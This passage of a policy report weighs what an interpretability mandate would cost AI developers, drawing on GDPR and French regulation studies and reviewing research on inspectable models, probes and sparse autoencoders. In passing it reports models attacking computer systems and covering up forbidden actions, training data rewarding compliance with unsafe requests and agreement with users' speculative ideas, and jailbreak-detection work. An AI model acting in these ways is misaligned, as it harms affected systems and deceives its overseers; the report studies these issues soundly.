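Martin and von Grafenstein reject that inference. They object that the method assumes the law makes storing data more expensive relative to computing, whereas the GDPR regulates both. This objection is not decisive, because every stored record brings duties such as keeping it secure and deleting it on request. Their other objections are stronger. The drop was largest among manufacturers, who handle less personal data than software or service companies. American investment in AI also more than doubled between 2018 and 2020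 while European investment stagnated, which would have opened a gap in cloud use even without a privacy law.

Venture capital is the third. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States and by 34.2 percent relative to the rest of the world, according to the newsletter Silicon Continent. The think tank ITIF describes this as a fall in investment in *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), but a count of deals leaves out their size. (Martin and von Grafenstein cite separate estimates in which the average deal shrank by up to 33.8 percent.)

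These are relative declines, since venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, and the American AI boom may have widened this gap too. The pattern within Europe gives some reason to blame the GDPR. PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment* reports that the fall in funding from investors outside the EU was over 10 percentage points greater for data-related ventures than for others, compared with a difference of about 5 points for investors inside the EU. But American investors turning to AI companies at home would have produced much the same pattern. The direction of the venture capital results is more credible than their size.

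### Foreign suppliers and uncertain rules

The GDPR also created a market for software to record consent, trace data through companies' systems and answer customers' requests. Start-ups entered to supply it, and several reached valuations above $1 billion. American firms came to dominate this market, while European ones remained marginal. Martin and von Grafenstein cite research that attributes this to the demand the GDPR created in North America as well, and to Europe's fragmented markets and weaker venture capital, which made it harder for European start-ups to grow. Porter expected strict rules to give a country's firms an early lead in the technology needed to comply. The GDPR did lead to new technology, but most of the commercial benefit went to firms outside Europe.

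The GDPR's broad wording is probably one reason it is costly. The law mostly sets principles and lets firms decide how to meet them, a flexibility similar to what Porter and van der Linde recommended. But six years after it took effect, almost 80 percent of German companies had not fully implemented it, and about as many called legal uncertainty a key challenge. In *Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025), an Amazon-funded review, industry experts said that the biggest and most persistent costs came from working out what the law required, more than from the technology. The GDPR is therefore flexible but unpredictable, and Article 13 of the AI Act could have the same problem.

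Organisations responded to this uncertainty differently. European websites cut their use of third-party tracking and other web technology by about 15 percent when the law took effect, but use had mostly recovered by the end of 2018, partly because regulators tolerated doubtful practices. Hospitals and universities were more cautious. One Scandinavian medical consortium reported that it had spent "more time ensuring GDPR compliance than on actual research activities".

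Statistical evidence on medicine is thinner. Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025) quotes a study finding that drug companies that had relied more on European trial sites started fewer trials and enrolled fewer patients after the GDPR. That comparison is more convincing than an earlier study of trial numbers, which Martin and von Grafenstein criticise for ignoring the pandemic. In Finland, however, research using medical registries declined not after the GDPR but after a later national law on the use of health data.

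Martin and von Grafenstein disagree about the remedy. Martin would loosen the restrictions on data. Von Grafenstein thinks the law's text already allows much of what researchers want, and would focus on applying it more clearly and quickly. If von Grafenstein is right, much of the damage came from how authorities and cautious lawyers applied the rule, and a better-run rule with similar aims would do less harm.

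### French rules that begin at 50 employees

The size at which a rule starts to apply can also affect innovation. French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and meet several other labour requirements. France has an unusually large number of firms just below this size. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) asked whether firms were also avoiding innovation, since a successful invention would make them grow past the threshold.

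They found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Above that threshold, innovation still rose with size, but more slowly. Firms of different sizes may innovate at different rates for other reasons, so the researchers also looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Firms normally innovate more when this happens, but those just under the threshold responded much less than the others, as one would expect if they were reluctant to grow.

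Aghion and colleagues estimated the loss for the whole economy by fitting a model of growth to these patterns, in which the rules have the same effect as a tax of about 2.6 percent on profits. The working paper put the loss of innovation at 5.4 percent. The version accepted by the American Economic Review raised this to 5.7 percent, enough to reduce annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. Most of the loss came from firms above a certain size innovating less, and a minor part came from fewer firms entering or from firms staying small. The estimate of the total loss depends on the model's assumptions, but the dip below the threshold is visible in the data.

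The loss affected only incremental innovation. Patents that later inventors cited heavily, or whose text was unusually novel, did not decline. To see why, suppose that a firm with 48 employees makes a profit of 400, and that crossing the size threshold costs 2.6 percent of all its profit. A minor improvement would add 10 to profit and two or three people to the staff. The firm would then owe 10.7 on its profit of 410, leaving it slightly worse off, so it drops the improvement. If a breakthrough added 200 to profit, the firm would owe 15.6 but still be 184.4 better off, so it still attempts the breakthrough.

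### Why the two rules had opposite effects

The GDPR reduced radical innovation and increased incremental innovation, while the French rules reduced only the incremental kind. The studies define the terms differently, which may explain some of the contrast. Blind and colleagues counted a product as radical if it was new to the firm's market, whether or not it involved a patent. Aghion and colleagues measured how novel or influential a patent was.

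The rules also work differently. The French threshold makes growth more expensive but does not restrict how a firm does its research, so firms still pursue projects with a large enough payoff. The GDPR affects the research itself. A new kind of product may need data that the firm has no permission to use, and its legality is harder to predict than an established product's. Meanwhile, the law often requires changes to existing products.

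This explanation is plausible but not established. Another study of labour law, Griffith and Macartney (2014), compared the subsidiaries of multinational companies across countries and found that stronger job protection reduced radical innovation and left incremental innovation unaffected. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that this is the opposite of their result. One difference is that job protection makes it more expensive to dismiss staff after a risky project fails, whereas the French threshold penalises success.

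An AI law could combine these effects. Thresholds based on computing power or revenue, like those in New York's RAISE Act, might discourage developers from growing slightly past them, as in France. An architecture mandate would affect the research itself, as the GDPR does. If the comparison holds, developers would keep improving designs they already know how to make inspectable, and innovation would suffer more in new kinds of model that nobody yet knows how to inspect.

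## Experiments on what inspectable AI models cost in capability

How much an architecture mandate would reduce capability depends mainly on how much extra compute the required models need, and for some kinds of AI that may be close to none. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts and hospitals should stop relying on opaque models with explanations attached and use models that people can interpret from the start. The argument applies best to tabular data, where each column means something to a person, such as age or number of previous arrests. On such data, a scorecard or a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a complicated model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

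Simple models do so well partly because many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so there is a fair chance that one of them is simple. Language models can also perform equally well with different internal workings, but that doesn't mean any of them is simple. A language model receives fragments of words rather than variables such as "age" or "previous arrests", and has to develop its own equivalents during training. To measure how much capability language models lose by being inspectable, researchers have to build inspectable ones and compare them with ordinary ones.

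### A transformer with most of its connections removed

The most readable design so far comes from OpenAI. Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, normally connect each unit to many others, so tracing a decision means following a huge number of weights at once. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each unit has only a few connections.

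Training starts with every connection in place. After each adjustment, the training program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training, and the sparsest models end up with only about one nonzero weight in a thousand.

The models learned to predict Python code, and most had eight layers. To measure how easy the models were to understand, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units, called a circuit, that could still perform the task when they froze every other unit at its average value.

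These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In the first layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark and another indicates which kind it is. A later component uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. When the researchers disabled only the units in a circuit, the model did much worse at the task, so it evidently relied on that circuit.

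These sparse models are highly inspectable, but Gao and colleagues report that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion a second on everything else. Better software would recover some of the loss, but the researchers argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could not match the efficiency of ordinary ones, because it would need extra wiring to route each weight separately. Training also wastes compute because many units end up doing nothing, though the researchers see considerable room for improvement there.

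Size is another obstacle. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to read, but the researchers could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think models of this kind are unlikely ever to reach the frontier, and suggest building a series of them up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), published a year after their work, still lists the amount of compute required and the size limit as unsolved problems.

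Later work has made weight-sparse transformers more useful to inspectors but has not reduced their loss in capability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

### Limiting how many units are active

A less demanding approach leaves the connections alone and limits how many units can be active at once. If only a few out of thousands respond to a given word, each is more likely to represent one recognisable thing.

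*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tested a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The main processing block in each layer has 8,192 units, but only the eight most active pass on a signal. Another AI model described what a unit responded to, then used only that description to predict whether the unit would be active on new text. Its predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent when the units came from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

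The ordinary model reached that error with only 1,024 units per block, an eighth as many. The sparse model must calculate all 8,192 values before selecting eight, so this part of the network takes about four times as much arithmetic to run, even though the step after the selection takes almost none.

The trade-off was fairly mild in these experiments. Reducing the number of active units from 64 to eight required making the block only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same error. Korznikov and colleagues therefore suggest that large, highly sparse models may not have to sacrifice performance. The result is encouraging, but it comes from 35 tiny models trained only on simple stories.

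*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) measured the capability penalty at a larger scale. In each layer, the model has to rewrite its internal state as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Storing a list for every layer would take too much memory, so the model calculates each feature from its position in the list. It also searches the list branch by branch instead of checking every entry.

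This model, with 1.3 billion parameters (roughly, weights), needed 20 billion tokens, or word fragments, of training text to reach about the same prediction error as an ordinary model reached with 3 billion, or 6.7 times as much text. Each token also took 1.2 to 2.1 times as long to process, so the total processing time was 8 to 14 times as long. A smaller version with about 200 million parameters needed 9.4 times as much text as an ordinary model, so the extra text required may shrink as models grow, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

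A penalty of 8 to 14 is much smaller than one of 100 to 1,000, though part of the reduction comes from making less of the model inspectable. In the design by Mack and colleagues, an inspector can see which features are active in each layer, but the connections between layers remain dense, so it is much harder to work out how one set of features leads to the next.

### A model that predicts through named concepts

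The largest inspectable language model in these experiments is Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026 and said in its announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), that it performed within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works:

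1. Before training, the team compiled a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, such as "shopping" and "dessert". A smaller AI model then marked which concepts appeared in each short passage of the training text.
2. A transformer reads the text and produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. An ordinary model would predict words directly from this list.
3. A concept module splits the hidden state into three parts. One is a weighted sum of the named concepts. Another is a weighted sum of about 101,000 further concepts that emerge during training and have no names. The last is a residual, which contains whatever the concepts fail to capture.
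4. The final layer turns each part into a contribution to the score of every possible next word, and adds the contributions up.

The last step involves no approximation. Suppose that the word "cream" gets a score of 5, of which "dessert" contributes 3, the other named concepts 0.5, the unnamed concepts 1 and the residual 0.5. An inspector can then state exactly how much "dessert" raised the score. (These numbers are illustrative.)

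The module makes up about 4 percent of Steerling's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect its share to fall below 1 percent in frontier models. This assumes that the concept library stays the same size as the model grows, but the team hopes to eventually reach millions of concepts. A million named concepts, in the uncompressed form the paper uses for them, would add about 7.7 billion parameters to a network that started with 5.7 billion. The team could probably compress them, as it already does for the unnamed ones.

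Labelling the text also takes compute, though apparently not much. The labelling model had about 0.6 billion parameters and processed 1.5 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, that is about 2 percent of the compute used to train Steerling, not counting the work of compiling the library.

### How much Steerling's design costs in performance

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module at several sizes and compute budgets. They report that the module lowered performance by a "small, fixed" amount that did not grow with scale. If that is right, mandating such an architecture would delay developers once but not slow them permanently.

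There is limited evidence that the capability loss stays fixed as models grow. According to the budgets in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, results for models with and without the interpretability module overlap only between about 10^19 and 10^20 training operations. Steerling used 7.6 × 10^22, 760 times the top of that range, and has no counterpart without the module. Its prediction error was 2.72, somewhat higher than the 2.61 forecast from the small models. The capability loss could plausibly stay fixed up to 8 billion parameters, but nobody has measured whether it does.

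A small rise in prediction error can also be expensive to remove, because error falls slowly as compute increases. For the team's ordinary models that predict one word at a time, error was roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.06. A developer whose design had a 1 percent higher error would therefore need

1.01^(1/0.06) ≈ 1.18

times as much compute to make up the difference. If the error were 5 percent higher, the developer would need about 2.3 times as much.

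The team also compared Steerling with six openly available models of similar size on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Steerling averaged 51.6 percent and the others 57.8 percent. The team presents this as a good result because they estimate that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling scored higher than two older models, Llama 2 (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3).

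Steerling's lead over the two older models came from mathematics. A late stage of training that included a lot of mathematical text raised its score on one of the two mathematics tests from 14 to 44 percent. On the five other tests, the older models each averaged about 64 percent and Steerling averaged 62. The models differ in training data as well as design, so these scores cannot isolate the concept module's effect on capability. They do show that a model with such a module can be reasonably capable at this size, and nobody has come close to showing the same for weight-sparse models.

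### What remains opaque in Steerling

Another reason Steerling loses little capability is that much of it remains opaque. By the team's measure, the named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88 percent of a word's score, and the residual accounts for the other 12. When the team removed the residual from a smaller test model, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts, performance fell enough that they kept the residual in Steerling. A mandate that banned such residuals would therefore reduce capability more than the published results suggest.

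The labels are imperfect too. An AI judge rated how well the words each named concept promotes fit its label, and the average was 3.8 out of 5. A forum post on GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that the concepts might make the model look interpretable without affecting its decisions. This is partly wrong, because the concepts' contributions are added into the word scores. But a concept labelled "dessert" could still carry information that its label doesn't mention.

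The most serious limitation is that the module sits after the transformer, so it shows which concepts fed into the final step but not how the transformer arrived at them. If such a model refused a bank loan because a concept called "credit risk" was strongly active, an inspector would not know what had activated that concept. Guide Labs offers other tools that estimate which parts of the input mattered, but the transformer is as hard to read as any other. Steerling would satisfy a rule that required an account of the last step, but probably not one that required a qualified person to be able to follow the model's internal workings.

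The table compares the four designs.

| Design | Largest version | What an inspector can follow | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Individual connections, on simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the compute, to train and to run |
| Parity bottleneck (Mack and colleagues) | 1.3 billion parameters | Active features in each layer | 8 to 14 times the training compute |
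| Sparse Transformer (Korznikov and colleagues) | Five layers | Active units in each layer | Eight times as many units per block |
| Concept module (Madsen and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters | Concepts that feed the final step | A "small" offset in prediction error; no direct comparison at full size |

The penalty is smaller for designs that let the inspector see less, so the table doesn't show that the penalty for a given level of transparency fell from 1,000 to nearly 1 in a year. The designs also differ in size and training data, so the ranking is only approximate.

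### The cost of analysing an ordinary model

Developers can avoid the compute penalty altogether by training an ordinary model and analysing it afterwards. The model's capability doesn't change, so the only cost is the analysis. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal state as a combination of a few features. If building such tools took a fifth as much compute as training the model, the total bill would be 1.2 times the original, compared with at least 8 times for the design by Mack and colleagues. (The one-fifth is an assumption for illustration.)

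The developer gives up accuracy. Researchers normally cannot check whether a sparse autoencoder has found the features a model uses, because nobody knows what those features are. Korznikov and colleagues could check because they had built a model whose units were already readable. On one layer, the sparse autoencoder's features had an average similarity of 0.47 to the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, a related tool that imitates the layer's whole calculation instead of only its output, scored 0.71. These tools clearly find something real, but they could mislead an inspector who relied on them.

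Mack and colleagues compared their inspectable model with an ordinary model paired with a sparse autoencoder. The inspectable model did at least as well at revealing known properties of the text, and did better on tests that altered features to change its behaviour. So the extra compute produces more reliable features, though the sparse autoencoder provides some of the same information with less compute.

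Inspecting a model also takes human time. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they examined by hand, even though the circuits performed simple tasks in models designed to be readable. In earlier work they cite on ordinary models, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features had thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections. AI may eventually do most of the analysis.

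As a compromise, developers could pair an ordinary model with one that is easier to inspect. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse companion alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. They changed the companion's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second task gave a weaker result. Customers could use the efficient model while inspectors studied the companion, which could cover a single subject, such as deception, to save compute. A rule that named one approved architecture would probably exclude this option.

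### Mathematical limits on simple explanations

Better engineering might reduce all these losses in capability, but there may be a limit it cannot remove. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats a model as a function f that turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. It measures a function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function.

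The central result is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f), the explanation g must differ from the model f on at least one input. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. That program would be shorter than K(f), which is a contradiction.

Counting shows why exact short explanations are rare. A rule that gives a yes or no answer based on ten yes-or-no facts has to cover 1,024 cases, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules. There are fewer than 2^101 programs of 100 bits or less. Hardly any of the possible rules can therefore have an exact explanation that short. (A trained model is not a randomly chosen rule, however, and the regularities it has learned may make it much easier to compress.)

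Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted capability, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error. This is a useful warning to a legislator who wants a one-page explanation that is always right, but it is much less of an obstacle to transparency mandates in general. The central result sets no minimum on how often a simpler explanation must fail, so it is consistent with an explanation that is wrong in one case in a billion. Rao also proves that an explanation of a model's behaviour over a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model, and a refused loan applicant needs only the limited explanation.

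More importantly, length doesn't determine whether people can understand something. A telephone directory is long, yet anyone can use it. An inspectable architecture organises the model so that people can read the parts they need, rather than replacing it with a shorter summary, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. The theorem does suggest that a complete account of a very capable model will be very long, even if every piece of it is clear. Gao and colleagues expect the same of their circuits.

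### Turning a compute penalty into a delay

The delay formula introduced earlier, ln k / ln G, gives the number of years a regulated developer needs to make up for a compute penalty of k. G is the yearly growth factor of effective compute, which is the amount of computing power a developer uses multiplied by how efficiently its methods use it. The delay is the time effective compute takes to grow k-fold.

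G is uncertain and changes over time. It combines growth in spending with improvements in chips and algorithms. If computing power grew fourfold each year and better algorithms made each unit 2.5 times as useful, G would be 10. The table gives the delay in years for that value, a lower one and a higher one, all of which are assumed rather than estimated.

| Compute penalty (k) | G = 4 | G = 10 | G = 30 |
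|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 14 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

With G at 10, a penalty of 2 causes a delay of about 3.6 months, and the design by Mack and colleagues would cause a delay of about 11 to 14 months. The delay depends on the logarithm of the penalty, so even a penalty of 100 causes a delay of only two years. Faster progress shortens every delay, but a shorter delay may matter just as much when more happens each year.

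These figures rest on several assumptions, most of which favour the mandate. The formula assumes that the design works at every size, which is currently not true of weight-sparse transformers. A rule requiring them would therefore stop developers from building frontier models until someone solved that problem. The formula also covers only training. A weight-sparse model also costs 100 to 1,000 times as much to run, which would make many uses too expensive even after the delay.

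The formula also holds only if inspectable models benefit fully from general improvements in algorithms. If G is 10 for ordinary models but none of the algorithmic gains carry over, the regulated developer's effective compute grows only fourfold a year. Its lag then increases each year by 1 − ln 4 / ln 10, or about 0.4 years, on top of the initial delay. In practice, some improvements would carry over, and researchers would find new ones specific to inspectable designs, especially if a mandate gave them a reason to look.

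Finally, the penalty depends on what developers would have built without the mandate. Many current models work through hard problems in written steps, which people can read even if the steps don't fully reflect the model's calculation. Some experimental designs instead pass intermediate results along as hidden numerical states. This can save compute, because the model doesn't have to turn each step into words and then process those words, and a long list of numbers can hold more information than a word. A transparency mandate might exclude such designs. If one of them could do the same work with half the compute, an inspectable model with a penalty of 10 against today's models would have a penalty of 20 against the excluded design. With G at 10, that would add 3.6 months to the delay.

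## Experiments and case reports on whether understanding a model improves it

Developers could offset an inspectable model's compute penalty if they used what they saw inside the model to improve it. The jewellery maker in Porter and van der Linde's example found a cheaper process when a rule made it deal with its waste water, and AI developers who had to look inside their models might also find something worth fixing. They could spot faults in training data, repair a trained model, design a better architecture or extract knowledge that people can use. But to offset a penalty of 8 in full, their discoveries would have to make training eight times as efficient, beyond anything that unregulated developers learned in the meantime.

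### Finding faults in training data

Faulty training data is the closest thing in AI to Porter's industrial waste, because the developer has paid for examples that teach the model the wrong thing. The faults matter particularly in post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves. One common kind of dataset contains pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one labeled. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the better ones, including any features they happen to share, so if they contain more emojis, the model will learn to use emojis.

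Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict such habits before training. They used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that were more active in the better answers, and expected training to strengthen these groups. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Dolci, a public dataset. The predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in how much each group changed. For changes that occurred only with a particular kind of question, the figure was 58 percent, partly because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1 percent of the data.

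The method uncovered examples in Dolci that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model did score worse on a safety test than it had before. It also became more likely to go along with users' speculative ideas about physics. The researchers tried several remedies, including deleting the words that carried an unwanted habit and lowering the training reward whenever the habit's feature was active. These two worked best on formatting habits such as bold text and emojis, and generally preserved accuracy. Ai2, the research institute behind Dolci, reports that such fixes did not sacrifice broader gains in capability.

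This is probably the clearest AI example of the benefit Porter and van der Linde expected from making firms gather information, although it shows accuracy being preserved, not raised. One remedy that worked in the study's controlled tests also needed no interpretability tool. During training, the developer instructs the model to show the unwanted habit, so that the model links the habit to the instruction, and then removes the instruction after training.

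*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger result from robotics. A 2025 study by Agia and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helps or harms a model, to identify harmful demonstrations. It achieved state-of-the-art results with 33 percent of the original data. Getting a better result from a third of the input is what the strong version of the Porter hypothesis predicts. However, influence functions work on ordinary networks, and using them doesn't require understanding how the network works.

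### Repairing a trained model

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) reduced hallucination in Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model using probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. They trained the probes on labels from a stronger model that could search the web. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes judged the withdrawals and corrections, and training rewarded the good ones.

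The complete system hallucinated 58 percent less than the original model, but only 10 points of the reduction came from Gemma itself becoming more accurate. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while Gemma was still writing it, which reduced hallucinations in the rest of the answer. The other 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the gain would therefore disappear if the developer switched off the monitoring. The monitoring caught only 56 percent of hallucinations, and Gemma mishandled 42 percent of those. Scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point fall on one test of general knowledge.

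The cost saving was larger. Scoring Gemma's attempts with probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the stronger model with web search, though the team still needed that model's labels to build the probes. The probes also did nearly 15 percentage points better than Gemma's written judgements at choosing the best of 256 attempted corrections, so Gemma's internal state contained useful information that its text did not. These results call for some caution because the team graded them with much the same tools that produced the training labels, though it also checked samples by hand. All the team members work at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

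Inspectable designs may make models easier to repair. Steerling, for example, predicts through named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes tracing an unwanted output to its concepts, finding similar training data, and adjusting a concept to correct the behaviour without retraining. Ordinary models lack these labelled controls, but developers can also change their behaviour with a better prompt or some extra training. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which those two methods often outperformed interpretability methods. The case for built-in concepts depends on whether they can outperform prompting and extra training.

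Developers of leading models use interpretability too. Anthropic tried several methods, including sparse autoencoders, while assessing Claude Opus 4.6 for unwanted behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the company's interpretability team used interpretability to find out why its models had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations are about safety, so any gain in capability would be a by-product.

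### Designing better architectures

Understanding models could most directly reduce the computation needed for training by leading to better architectures. A transformer's attention mechanism compares each word fragment with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Researchers have long looked for a replacement that needs less computation, and studies of how attention works gave them some guidance.

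*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) examined induction heads, the parts of transformers that complete repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" appears again later, an induction head predicts "Potter". The paper proposed that this mechanism might explain most of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given. Its evidence was strong for small models but only correlational for larger ones.

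In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues used tasks of this kind to find where mechanisms that need less compute fell short of attention. They concluded that a replacement had to adapt its calculation to the input and reach any distance back in the text, without needing more weights for longer texts. Their design, Hyena, had all three properties. At 335 million parameters, it matched a transformer's prediction error with 20 percent less training compute, and on texts of 64,000 tokens it ran 100 times as fast as attention. *Zoology* (2023) calls this approach mechanistic design. Orgad and colleagues say that induction heads also influenced Mamba, another alternative to the transformer.

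In the delay formula, a 20 percent saving corresponds to a penalty of 0.8, which puts a developer about five weeks ahead if effective compute grows tenfold a year. The same saving would reduce an inspectable design's penalty from 8 to 6.4. This assumes that the saving holds at larger sizes and carries over to other designs, which the experiment did not test. The researchers made the discovery by studying ordinary transformers, without using an inspectable one.

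Trial and error can produce similar gains. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by Alibaba's Qwen group, compared more than 30 variants of attention in models of up to 15 billion parameters. The best one added a gate that multiplies the output of each attention head by numbers between 0 and 1, so it can weaken a signal but not strengthen it. It raised the score on a general-knowledge test from 58.8 to 60.8 percent and added less than 2 percent to the running time. Most of the explanation came afterwards, including the finding that the ordinary model directed 46.7 percent of its attention to the first token of a text and that the gate cut this to 4.8 percent.

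Orgad and colleagues hope that interpretability will replace some of this searching by narrowing which designs are worth trying. That would be most valuable for expensive trials, such as those on the largest models. Hyena suggests that interpretability can help in this way, but the Qwen result shows that developers can improve an architecture first and understand it later.

### Learning what a model knows

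AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its internal state for concepts that grandmasters might not know (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). They kept only concepts that contained something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that another AI system could learn from examples.

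Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on a few of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but on a small number of puzzles. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean they solved 13 of 52 before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 after. The fourth player solved only one more. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the researchers acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. On one concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a later puzzle. The players' comments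 are perhaps better evidence that they learned something, since they described some ideas as new and even "not natural".

This experiment mainly improved people rather than an AI system. In a separate test, strengthening a known chess concept inside AlphaZero did help it solve puzzles about that concept. Developers may also be able to sell the knowledge they extract from models. Goodfire lists 2026 projects on Alzheimer's biomarkers and on explaining 4.2 million genetic variants. Sales of such discoveries could offset the financial cost of a mandate without improving AI capability.

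### Where simpler methods did better

Researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would make many of these improvements routine. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the tools could do something useful that simpler methods could not. They tried to detect harmful requests, including those hidden by jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards. The team trained its detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. It expected sparse autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should pick up the harmful intent and ignore accidental details.

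Instead, a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, was almost perfect even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority, though it did not consider autoencoders useless.

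Its one positive result was that the features revealed a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team corrected this before comparing the methods, so the linear probe benefited too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could also detect such flaws. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers recall being "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared whenever they found a strong enough method to compare against.

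Part of the trouble may be that the tools often find the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of the true features in an artificial test where the researchers knew the right answers. This doesn't undermine the results on Dolci, because Bhalla and colleagues checked their predictions against the actual effects of training. A tool can evidently help predict a model's behaviour without accurately describing how the model works.

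These failures also don't show that examining a model's internals is pointless, because the tool that performed best, a linear probe, uses them too and takes little compute. But a probe can only detect something the developer has already thought of and labelled, and it doesn't explain how the model works, so it wouldn't make a model inspectable.

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards solving specific problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had originally hoped to understand neural networks completely. Lindsey's reasons include the urgency of present safety problems, so the shift doesn't imply that full understanding would be useless. But an architecture mandate would require something close to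 full understanding, and these two leading teams now expect more immediate value from partial understanding.

### Why case reports overstate the average gain

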